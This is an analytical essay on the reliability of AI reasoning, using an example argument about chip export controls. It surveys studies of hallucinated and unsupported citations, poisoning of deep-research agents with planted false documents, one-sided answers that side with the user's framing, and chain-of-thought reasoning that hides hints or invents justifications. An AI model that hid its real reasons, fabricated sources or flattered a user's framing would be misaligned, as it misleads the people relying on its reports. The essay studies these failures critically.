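Technical forecasts can be checked against a definite answer, but only later. Many forecasts about AI can now be checked, and forecasters have done badly on them. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at 5%. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September, and the Riemann proof followed in November.

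A strict judge might hesitate to count either one, because the Clay Institute hasn't awarded a prize and Alpöge chose the approach for the Riemann proof. If the forecast did come true, its Brier score is 0.90, where 1 is the worst. An earlier miss was smaller. AI probably caught up with the superforecasters a few months sooner than the trend had suggested.

One explanation is that these misses are a single mistake. Suppose forecasters give each of ten advances a 5% chance. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them happen is about one in ten trillion. But if all ten depend on whether AI progress speeds up, and that has a 5% chance, they will all happen one time in 20, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will then seem to have underestimated every one. On this view, people underestimated progress between 2022 and 2026, but their future errors may not be in the same direction.

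The other explanation is that the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start with a base rate and adjust it a little for the case, while those who reason from one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, do worse. In AI, one big idea may have been the better guide. This is *scaling laws*, the regular improvement of models as developers increase their size, data and computing. If that is right, forecasters who rely on base rates will keep underestimating AI progress.

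We can't yet tell the two explanations apart, because a few years of rapid progress amount to little more than one observation. A list of famous misses also can't show how well calibrated the forecasts were, because it leaves out the ones that turned out well. Still, repeated errors in the same direction are a good reason to distrust a confident claim that AI won't do something soon.

Asking an AI forecaster to take a faster view of AI progress doesn't fix the problem. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Scott Alexander that the model then raises its estimates on every question about AI without really working out what faster progress would lead to.

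For the chip argument, this matters most if its 90% comes largely from a base rate. A base rate is good evidence only if the next four years resemble the past, which they won't if something, possibly AI itself, makes building machines much quicker.

### Does skill at proofs carry over?

The mathematical results might suggest that a model able to settle a 90-year-old problem can be trusted about chip factories. One reason for doubt is that a reliable checker makes failures harmless. If s is the share of a model's arguments that are correct, f is the share of its wrong arguments that pass the check, and every correct argument passes, then

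$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)f}$$

Suppose only one argument in ten is correct:

| Wrong arguments that pass | Passing arguments that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |

A proof checked in Lean is close to the most reliable kind of argument a model can give, provided the formal statement is right. OpenAI's model failed on thousands of problems, but those failures don't make the proofs Lean accepted any less certain. An essay about chip policy that is judged by whether it sounds right is probably much less reliable, even though the model may be equally good at both tasks.

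The other difference is that most of what matters to the chip question is missing from the prompt, such as how well A's prototype machines work or what foreign ministers will decide in 2028, and a longer argument can't supply those facts. In mathematics, the agreed axioms already determine the answer, so enough correct reasoning will find it. The training signal is also weaker for policy judgments, because they may never be scored, while a program can score a proof today.

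Some of the skill may well carry over anyway. A checker only rejects bad proofs. Coming up with a good proof for a hard problem takes planning and the ability to abandon a dead end, which are also useful in engineering. Sutherland expects most of the October results to be correct or fixable, which suggests that the model is fairly reliable without Lean, at least in mathematics. Programs can also check many parts of engineering problems. Ding and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that run programs proposed by a language model and keep the ones that score well.

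Models have also become better at mathematics and forecasting over the same few years. But newer models are better at nearly everything, which weakens this as evidence of transfer.

Skill doesn't always carry over even between two kinds of mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini had an advertised score of 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics contest. On one of the proof-writing tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, it scored 6%, while o3, which had done slightly worse on the contest, scored 22%. If a contest score is such a poor guide to writing proofs in a simple notation, it would be rash to infer much from it about a model's arguments on export controls. Some skill probably transfers, but a mathematics benchmark can't show how much.

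### How to check the chip argument

Ding and colleagues rank checks by strength. Formal verifiers are at the top, with tests that a computer can run and physical experiments below them, and human judgment, weak signals and a model's own opinion are at the bottom. The chip argument's premises are spread over most of that range:

| Premise | Best available check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
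| 1. Export controls will hold | Scored forecasts, then the outcome | What governments will decide before 2030 |
| 2. Too few machines will get past the controls | A count of machines, multiplied by output per machine | Machines that nobody has counted |
| 3. A's own machines will not be ready | Tests of prototypes | Progress after the tests, and results A keeps secret |
| 4. Older machines cannot give usable yields | A trial production run | Whether better engineers could do more |
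| 5. No other route will work | A search for counterexamples | Routes that nobody has thought of |

Premise 4 is the closest to something a laboratory could test. A successful production run would refute it, but a failed one would show only that this team failed with this process. Premise 2 involves some arithmetic that a model or a calculator can do perfectly. If volume production takes 40 machines and A has 12, the premise holds for now, but the 12 is an estimate because smugglers try to hide the machines.

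Premises 1 and 3 are forecasts. A system whose past forecasts scored well could provide useful probabilities for them, though its record would come mostly from questions that settle within months. Premise 5 is the hardest to support, because a single working alternative route would refute it. A model can list ten other routes and explain why each would fail, but no such list can establish the premise, however long, because it will look thorough even if it omits a route that works.

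Lean could check only the inference from the premises to the conclusion. Somebody would first have to define "in volume" and state explicitly that every way of making the chips falls under one of the premises. The proof would then take a few lines, with all five premises as assumptions.

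## How do unsupported steps get into an argument, and how common are they?

Lean would reject a proof of the chip conclusion if any step didn't follow. Nothing checks an essay this way before people read it, so it can contain unsupported steps, which neither the cited evidence nor the earlier steps justify.

Suppose the user asks the model to expand the chip argument and cite sources. The longer version could contain any of these faults:

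| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | "A 2026 test report found A's prototype machine unusable." Nobody wrote such a report. |
| The source exists but doesn't say that | "The trade minister promised to keep the controls until 2030." The linked speech only announces a review. |
| The premise is true but the next step doesn't follow | "Last year's trial run had poor yields, so older machines cannot give usable yields by 2030." |
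| An unstated premise carries the weight | "A has only 12 machines, so volume production is impossible." This assumes a meaning for "volume" and an output per machine. |
| A base rate or rival explanation is missing | "The phone's chip must have come from a small prestige batch." Smuggled machines would explain it too. |
| "May" turns into "will" | "Governments may tighten the controls in 2028" becomes "once the controls tighten in 2028". |

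A reader can catch an invented source by opening the link and a misused one by reading the page. An argument can have the other faults even when every fact it cites is accurate.

### Why a model guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both stages of a model's training, first on a large body of text and then on answering questions, encourage plausible falsehoods. For the first stage they have a theorem. Even if every statement in the training text were true, a model that fits the text well would still produce some false ones:

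$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, |V| is the number of valid statements it could make, and |E| is the number of plausible false ones. The term err_sort is the error rate of a rule that calls a statement true if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|. This error rate is measured on a mixture of half true statements from the training text and half randomly chosen falsehoods. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total that the training text gives them. It is small for a model that fits the text well.

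The rule can go wrong in two ways. If it accepts a falsehood, the model writes that falsehood fairly often. If it rejects truths, they lie below the threshold, where the model's total probability roughly matches the text's. At most |V|/|E| of that total can belong to truths, so the rest belongs to falsehoods.

Birthdays are the standard example, because they follow no pattern and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model that has only completed this stage will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that good text prediction leads to fabrication even under ideal conditions. The number of machines that country A has smuggled in is more like a birthday than a spelling rule, since a model can't work it out from anything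 else it has learned.

A model could avoid such errors by writing "I don't know", but most tests discourage that. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost a point, the guess would earn p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which beats "I don't know" only if p is above 50%. According to Kalai and colleagues, most of the benchmarks that developers compete on use the first scoring rule. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

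The theorem is proven, within its assumptions. Kalai and colleagues also make a good argument that test scores keep models bluffing after further training, but they didn't train the same model under both scoring rules to see whether the bluffing changed.

The evidence about training on human preferences is weaker and mixed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that such training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. It notes that even WildBench, a benchmark that gives partial credit for uncertainty, can score "I don't know" below an answer with minor fabrications. But a benchmark's scoring guide doesn't show what training did to any model. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which preference training reduced fabrications, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Preference training may remove some false claims and make the remaining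 ones sound more confident, but that is conjecture.

### Agreeing with the question

The user's wording may prompt some unsupported steps, and others may serve to defend an answer the model reached early. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public AI search systems on 303 questions. Several were *deep-research agents*, which use a language model to search the web over many steps and write a report with citations. Of the questions, 168 were about public debates and were worded in favor of one side, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels.

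Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for the user's apparent position and one against it. In August 2025, the share of one-sided answers from deep-research agents ranged from 55% for GPT-5 to 95% for Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode. Some of these answers were one-sided because the question asked for only one side, as when a person asks why something can't happen. But the researchers also show GPT-5 giving one-sided answers to opposite framings of the same debate, each time supporting the side the question favored.

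The answers were more careful in tone than in content. Fewer than 20% of any deep-research agent's debate answers were both one-sided and written with the highest level of confidence. So a hedged tone doesn't show that a model has considered the other side. If one user asks why country A will fail and another asks how it will succeed, the first might get the five premises and the second five different ones, all in the same cautious tone.

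### Does the source exist?

Invented references are the easiest fault to count. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the web addresses that ten systems, all from 2025 or earlier, cited in answers to research questions. They looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By that measure, the systems invented 3% to 13% of their addresses. The archive is incomplete, so some of the pages counted as invented may have been real.

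The two deep-research agents had a combined rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. The combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rate of 13.3% and supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search models, so the results don't show that longer research generally produces more invented references.

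Dead links are also easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a small program that tests links, and let them correct their own answers. The share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three, though the program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, used the same program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged.

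### Does the source support the sentence?

A working link says little about whether the page supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports, then fetched the cited pages and used another model to compare them with the sentences. They published these results in May 2026:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
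|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 on support, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 by 58.7% to 51.8%. If each premise of the chip argument had one such citation and the failures were independent, all five citations would support their premises 27% of the time with Opus 4.5 and 2% of the time with GPT-5.4. (That isn't the probability that the premises are true, since a badly cited claim can still be correct.)

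The test is harsh, though. A claim failed if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage also counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, so some sentences may have failed because they were checked against a page cited only for a later sentence. Onweller and colleagues report using 130 questions, but every model's completion rate is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that the table covers only 30.

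More searching made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models had too much material to keep track of. Longer research may also lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support. A long list of working links is therefore poor evidence that somebody has checked the argument.

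*DeepTRACE* has a more lenient measure, which counts a statement as unsupported only if none of the sources listed in the answer supports it. These are the results for deep-research agents in August 2025:

| System | Relevant statements without support | Citations that support their sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot | 90.2% | 62.1% |
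| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5's reports were long, so a 12.5% rate still means about 15 unsupported statements per report. These would do little harm if they were all about the history of chipmaking, but a single one about A's prototype could leave premise 3 unsupported.

The worst figures are somewhat doubtful. Perplexity's reports had about six citations each, of which 58% were accurate, so three or four citations per report supported their sentences. Yet the first column implies that hardly any report contained even one supported relevant statement. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The judge was usually GPT-5, which may have favored its own reports, and its verdicts on support correlated with people's at only 0.62. GPT-5's lead is probably too large to come entirely from flawed judging, but the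 exact percentages are unreliable.

Models sometimes cite a page that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the way agents find sources. Search systems often rank texts by similarity of meaning, so a search for the claim that a treatment reduces a symptom brings up papers that mention both, including papers that found no effect. In the same way, an article reporting that A's lithography project is ahead of schedule would be a close match for premise 3, which it contradicts. Rasheed and colleagues did no experiment to test this explanation, but it would account for the gap between the "on topic" and "supports the claim" columns.

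### Mistakes in the notes

A deep-research system often consists of several agents that pass text to each other. Searchers extract or summarize web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes or assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues compared what each agent wrote with what it had received in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026). They tested three open-source systems on 20 research questions and counted missing citations and claims that the agent's material didn't support.

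| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying passages from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarizing one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarizing several pages together | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Producing the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The percentages are the shares of sampled sentences or passages that an automated judge labeled as containing a mistake. The judge's labels matched people's on 76% of 50 test sentences. Agents did quite well with single pages and much worse when they combined pages.

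Most mistakes in the finished reports arose late in the process. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 84.7% of them started with the orchestrator. About 31% of the mistakes in AI-Q's final reports were claims that the agent's material didn't support, and the rest were citation errors, such as a correct claim that had lost its source. TrajectoryKit used a small model at every stage, and 95% of the mistakes in its reports were unsupported claims. A typical one was a precise, invented statistic attached to a real source. Model quality may therefore matter more than how many times information passes from one stage to another, but Hirsch and colleagues didn't test this by running the same system with different models.

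When AI-Q's orchestrator received the original passages instead of the researchers' notes, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors are about four points each, so the improvement could be due to chance.

A note can lose a qualification, for example by changing "governments may tighten the controls" to "governments will tighten the controls". The orchestrator can then copy the note faithfully and still mislead the user. Hirsch and colleagues' method should catch this kind of change, but they didn't count dropped qualifications separately, so their figures don't show how common they are.

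Rasheed and colleagues describe two similar cases from The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. In one, the plan was to test several settings, but later versions of the code effectively tested only one, and the paper still described the broader test. In the other, the goal was to reduce computation without losing accuracy. Accuracy improved but computation increased, and the paper still claimed better efficiency. Rasheed and colleagues think the original requirements get lost because they exist only as text far back in the model's input. They add that a second agent reviewing the draft often won't catch the problem, because it works from the same evidence as the writer.

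### When the source itself is false

An agent can also report its sources accurately and still be wrong because one of those sources is wrong. Zhu, Li and colleagues (July 2026) tested this on 100 research tasks in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* For each task, they chose a false conclusion, had a model write documents supporting it, and inserted those documents into the search results of two open-source agents, each running on three models. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

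Without a planted document, no report reached the false conclusion. With one, 54.7% did. Two more documents raised the average only to 61.0%, and adding further ones didn't help. The position of the documents in the search results hardly mattered, but these things did:

| What varied | Share of reports misled |
|---|---|
| Planted before the research began | 40.5% |
| Planted during the research | 44.2% |
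| Planted just before the final writing | 85.5% |
| Written like a research paper | 61.0% |
| Written like a social media post | 37.5% |
| From an institution with high authority | 61.0% |
| From an institution with low authority | 46.2% |

The timing results suggest that further research sometimes leads agents to drop a false claim, and that they are easily misled by one that arrives at the end. Google's Gemini Deep Research was somewhat harder to mislead. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports after one document and 54% after three, but in 8% when the institutions had low authority.

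The models could recognize these documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search all rejected it, and three of those five also ran the agents. When writing proofs, models likewise make bad inferences that they reject when shown them in isolation. In both cases, models able to find an error didn't necessarily do so while writing something longer.

Telling an agent to verify its evidence helped somewhat. In one of the two systems, adoption fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim brought it to 20–58%.

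Zhu and colleagues made sure there was a polished fake for the agents to find, so the 54.7% is not the rate at which agents reach false conclusions in ordinary use. It is more like a measure of how little false evidence it takes to mislead them. In the chip argument, one convincing but false report about A's prototype could be enough to reverse premise 3. The citation would also pass every test described so far, since the link would work and the page would contain exactly what the model cited it for.

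### When every citation is right

These audits mostly compare sentences with sources and rarely check whether one sentence supports the next. In the chip example, a page about last year's trial run could fully support the statement that yields were poor, so the citation would pass an audit. The mistake is in the conclusion drawn from it, "so older machines cannot give usable yields by 2030". Hirsch and colleagues discard sentences that don't need a citation before they look for mistakes, and they may discard some sentences that draw a conclusion as a result.

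An assumption the user didn't ask for can decide the conclusion even if all the figures are accurate. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (Sharma and Suchdev, 2026), two agents compared Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, and some runs asked for special attention to long-term growth potential. Among the reports that named a winner on growth, those from an OpenAI model considered risk or predictability and chose Microsoft, while those from an Anthropic model went by the speed of growth and chose Alphabet. Neither agent asked what the user meant. The experiment illustrates the problem, but it had only 36 runs and one pair of companies, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The phrase "in volume" is similarly undefined in the chip argument, so a model can decide the answer by choosing a number for it.

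*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) examines inference outside mathematics. It draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who separated a claim from its *grounds* (the evidence) and its *warrant* (the reason the evidence supports the claim). In the example about yields, the grounds are last year's results and the claim is that older machines won't be good enough. The missing warrant is that A's engineers can't improve much by 2030, which looks much less certain once it is written down.

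Zhao and colleagues had three trained annotators compare pairs of reports on eight qualities, including evidence, warrants, and acknowledgment of uncertainty and counterarguments. Without guidance, the annotators agreed on which report was better 70% of the time. With questions written for each pair, they agreed 82% of the time. The reports judged worse tended to have missing warrants, smooth transitions in place of inferences, or claims that couldn't all be true together. But these comparisons don't measure how many unsupported steps a report contains, and the better report in a pair could still have many.

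Models are unreliable judges of how well a report is argued. GPT-5 matched the annotators' choices 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the source of the questions, and a model that Zhao and colleagues trained to judge reports matched them 73% to 75% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also planted defects in 300 cases. OpenAI's o3 was comparatively likely to prefer the defective report when the defect was a missing warrant (the reason connecting evidence to a claim), perhaps because it supplied the reason itself, as people may also do. Other model judges tended to favor reports that were longer but no better.

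Tests that locate the first wrong step work best where the rules are exact, as in the logic benchmark on which models wrote invalid proofs. Neither that benchmark nor *GRACE* measures how often steps in a long strategic argument are wrong. *GeopoliticalQA*, where models did worse on inferences than on facts, is closer in subject, but it graded whole answers rather than individual steps.

In a policy argument, it may be unclear which step is the first wrong one. Suppose two engineers read the chip argument. One objects to premise 4 because a bad trial run is weak evidence about yields in 2030. The other accepts premise 4 as a fair reading of the evidence but objects to premise 5 because nobody has looked into other routes. A benchmark that tests for the first wrong step would have to mark one of them wrong.

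## Does the written argument show why the model reached its conclusion?

A reader who checks every step of the chip argument and finds no errors still doesn't know whether those steps led the model to its conclusion. The model might have relied on something it never wrote down, such as the country's name or the way the user phrased the question. Asking the model doesn't resolve this, because its reply could also misstate what it relied on. Claude, for example, gave a clear but wrong account of how it had added 36 and 59. Researchers therefore change the prompt and check whether the written reasoning reflects the change, or change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes too.

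### The hint test

A hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases to see whether it acknowledges the hint's influence.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A), which made the models more likely to choose (A) on the real question. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), reordering cut accuracy by up to 36%, and the models' explanations justified whichever answer the model had picked without ever mentioning the reordering.

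In 2025 Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that omitted hints was longer on average, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space. In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time but, in most of the test settings, mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead, so a reader wouldn't have seen the real reason the model chose it.

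Other models acknowledge hints more often. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The rate at which their reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The average across all models was 53.9% when the hint was the user's opinion and 35.5% when it was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. The prompt "I think country A will fail. Do you agree?" contains the user's opinion as a hint.

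These rates are for the chain of thought. Disclosure was much less common in the final answers. In Young's other paper on hints, for example, a keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers.

The percentages depend on how the models' reasoning is classified. Young cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Anthropic notes that its tests were contrived and that the quiz questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. A low score means that models often fail to report one planted influence, but other parts of their reasoning may still be true.

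### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second reverses the first, so one answer must be yes and the other no. For example, the first question might be whether one film came out later than another, and the second would swap the films.

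Gemini 2.5 Flash often contradicted itself on two questions about an Indian river and an Argentine salt flat. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it said no in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. But it also said no in 126 of 200 attempts when asked whether the salt flat was south of the river. In one of those 126 attempts, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it convincing.

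In other pairs, a model changed the facts, giving the same film different release dates so that the answer could stay the same. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if the model was much less accurate on one version than on the other, and if its errors matched a general lean toward yes or no on questions of that type:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
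| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The reasoning models did very well here, with only two bad pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. This is consistent with that model's 25% on the hint test, which measures how often the model reports a hint that swayed its answer. The test here measures how often the model contradicts itself across all pairs, so a model that is rarely swayed could do well on it and still not report the influence when it is swayed.

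Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question may instead make a model recall different facts. The written argument would then accurately show the model's reasons, and the error would be only in what it recalled. However, they could partly predict which way a model would lean from its internal state before it had written any reasoning, which counts against this explanation. They call their evidence preliminary.

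A model can more easily find a respectable case for either answer on strategic questions than on film dates or latitudes. For example, GPT-5.4 gave a 75% probability to American strikes on Iran and 60% to sanctions or diplomacy taking priority. So the low rates in the table may not hold for the chip question. A user can test this by asking in one conversation whether A will succeed by 2030 and in another whether it will fail. If the model answers yes to both, at least one of its arguments isn't the real reason for its answer.

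### The deletion test

The other approach changes the reasoning instead of the question. Lanham and colleagues developed it in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for its answer at that point. If the answer stopped changing early on, the later sentences were probably *post-hoc* reasoning, written after the model had in effect decided. In other versions of the test, they inserted mistakes into the reasoning or reworded it.

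Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. These are some of the results for judging whether a film review is positive and for school-level mathematics:

| Model | Removals that changed the answer, reviews | Removals that changed the answer, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
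| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that o4-mini genuinely reasons step by step, while the reasoning of most general-purpose models is decorative. But the o4-mini figures are hard to believe. When they showed it a single sentence of its reasoning about a review, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have matched about half the time, so losing the other sentences can't explain such a low rate. Perhaps many of o4-mini's replies contained no answer that the program could read, in which case the 88.3% is inflated.

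The low figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude are more plausible, because these tasks are easy. Claude clearly didn't need the steps for film reviews, since it was slightly less accurate when it reasoned than when it answered straight away.

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studied mainly common sense and analytical reasoning problems, which are closer to a policy question than arithmetic is. It compared the answer each model favored before reasoning with its final answer. Ordinary chat models changed their answer in 25% of cases, reasoning models in 24%, and smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output in 65%. When the reasoning models changed their answer, they were more likely than the chat models to move to the right one.

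### What an unchanged answer can mean

If removing a step leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not have relied on that step, or the argument may have had more support than it needed. Suppose a model argues that A will fail because it lacks the machines, and also because it lacks the engineers to run them. Either reason would be enough, so deleting just one leaves the conclusion unchanged. The results of a test that deletes one step at a time would therefore suggest that neither reason mattered, even if the model had relied on both. Only deleting them together would show that they mattered. A thorough test would have to try every combination of steps, and an argument with ten steps has 1,023 combinations.

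A model may also work out a missing intermediate result from the steps around it. Lanham and colleagues make the related point about truncation that reasoning written after the decision can still correctly describe how the model decided.

Kimi-K2.5 is a less clear case of redundant support than it looks. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems was 2% without written reasoning and 96% with it, yet removing any one sentence hardly ever mattered. But without reasoning it was also right about only 3% of film reviews, when guessing would get about half right. Some of the failures were therefore probably unreadable answers here too, which makes the 94-point gain on the mathematics problems doubtful.

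Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, have a better way to measure what a step contributes. They stop the chain just before the step, let the model finish from there 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. Then they do the same from just after the step:

$$\text{contribution} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{chain with the step}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{chain before it})$$

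In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences suggesting that it might have made a mistake. The first had no effect, but the second led it to a sign error in one point's coordinates and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to about 94%. The two sentences read almost alike, and nobody could have told from the text which one mattered. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps, the models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable.

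These results also show redundancy. In 61% of its responses with thinking turned on, the small model Qwen3-1.7B was more likely than not to reach the right answer from the first step onward, up from 24% without thinking. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But the model still wrote out its reasoning every time it finished from an early step, so the result could equally mean that it knew several routes to the answer and needed to write down any one of them.

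### When a model can't do without the text

There is a good argument that written reasoning must sometimes affect the answer. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, its answer has to depend on them. For example, a model that can't multiply two long numbers in one go has to write down partial results and build on them.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by changing one step in a correct chain, cutting off everything after it, and making the model continue. When they altered a number in the step, Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, reached a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on easy word problems and 64.5% of the time on hard multi-step arithmetic. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, the figures were about 12% and 78%. Du and colleagues likewise found that responses to hard competition problems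 almost always contained at least one step that changed the likely outcome, while many responses to easy ones contained none.

Jia and Mu tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output followed planted errors much less often, and its rates didn't rise steadily with difficulty. Uncertainty about the facts may also explain the results on factual questions. Gemma followed the planted error in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7% on a set of miscellaneous world facts. Many of the planted errors asserted a wrong answer, and a model that isn't sure of a fact may repeat that answer. The output then depends on the text only because the model copied a claim, which doesn't show that it followed the argument.

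The difficulty of the chip question doesn't make the written steps necessary. A model has to work out a hard sum to get the answer, but it can say "no, about 90%" without working through the five premises. The chip question is more like the informal problems that Lewis-Lim and colleagues used, where the reasoning usually didn't change the answer.

Even text that changes the answer may leave out the reason for the change. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted hints, and found that some of the R1-trained models grew more confident in the hinted answer as they reasoned, without ever mentioning the hint. In other models, the reasoning openly cited the hint as a reason for the answer but hardly changed the answer's probability, which was high from the start. The deletion test measures whether the text influences the answer, so it can't replace the hint test, which measures whether the text reports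 other influences.

### Judging the argument and trusting the model

An unfaithful argument, one that doesn't show why the model reached its conclusion, can still be sound. If the five premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, country A will fail, even if the model picked the conclusion first and wrote the premises to fit. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between how unfaithful a chain of reasoning was and whether its answer was correct.

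But readers who can't check the premises treat the argument partly as testimony. They assume that a well-informed system weighed these reasons and would have said something else if the reasons had been different. How much the model's verdict is worth as testimony depends on how often the model would give it in each case:

$$\frac{P(\text{A fails} \mid \text{verdict})}{P(\text{A succeeds} \mid \text{verdict})} = \frac{P(\text{A fails})}{P(\text{A succeeds})} \times \frac{P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{A fails})}{P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{A succeeds})}$$

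Suppose a reader thinks a country has a 50% chance of failing, and the model predicts that it will fail. If the model predicts failure for 90% of the countries that go on to fail and 30% of those that succeed, the ratio of those rates is 3, and the reader should move to 75%. If it predicts failure for 90% of both groups, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 50%, even though the written argument could be word for word the same as in the first case.

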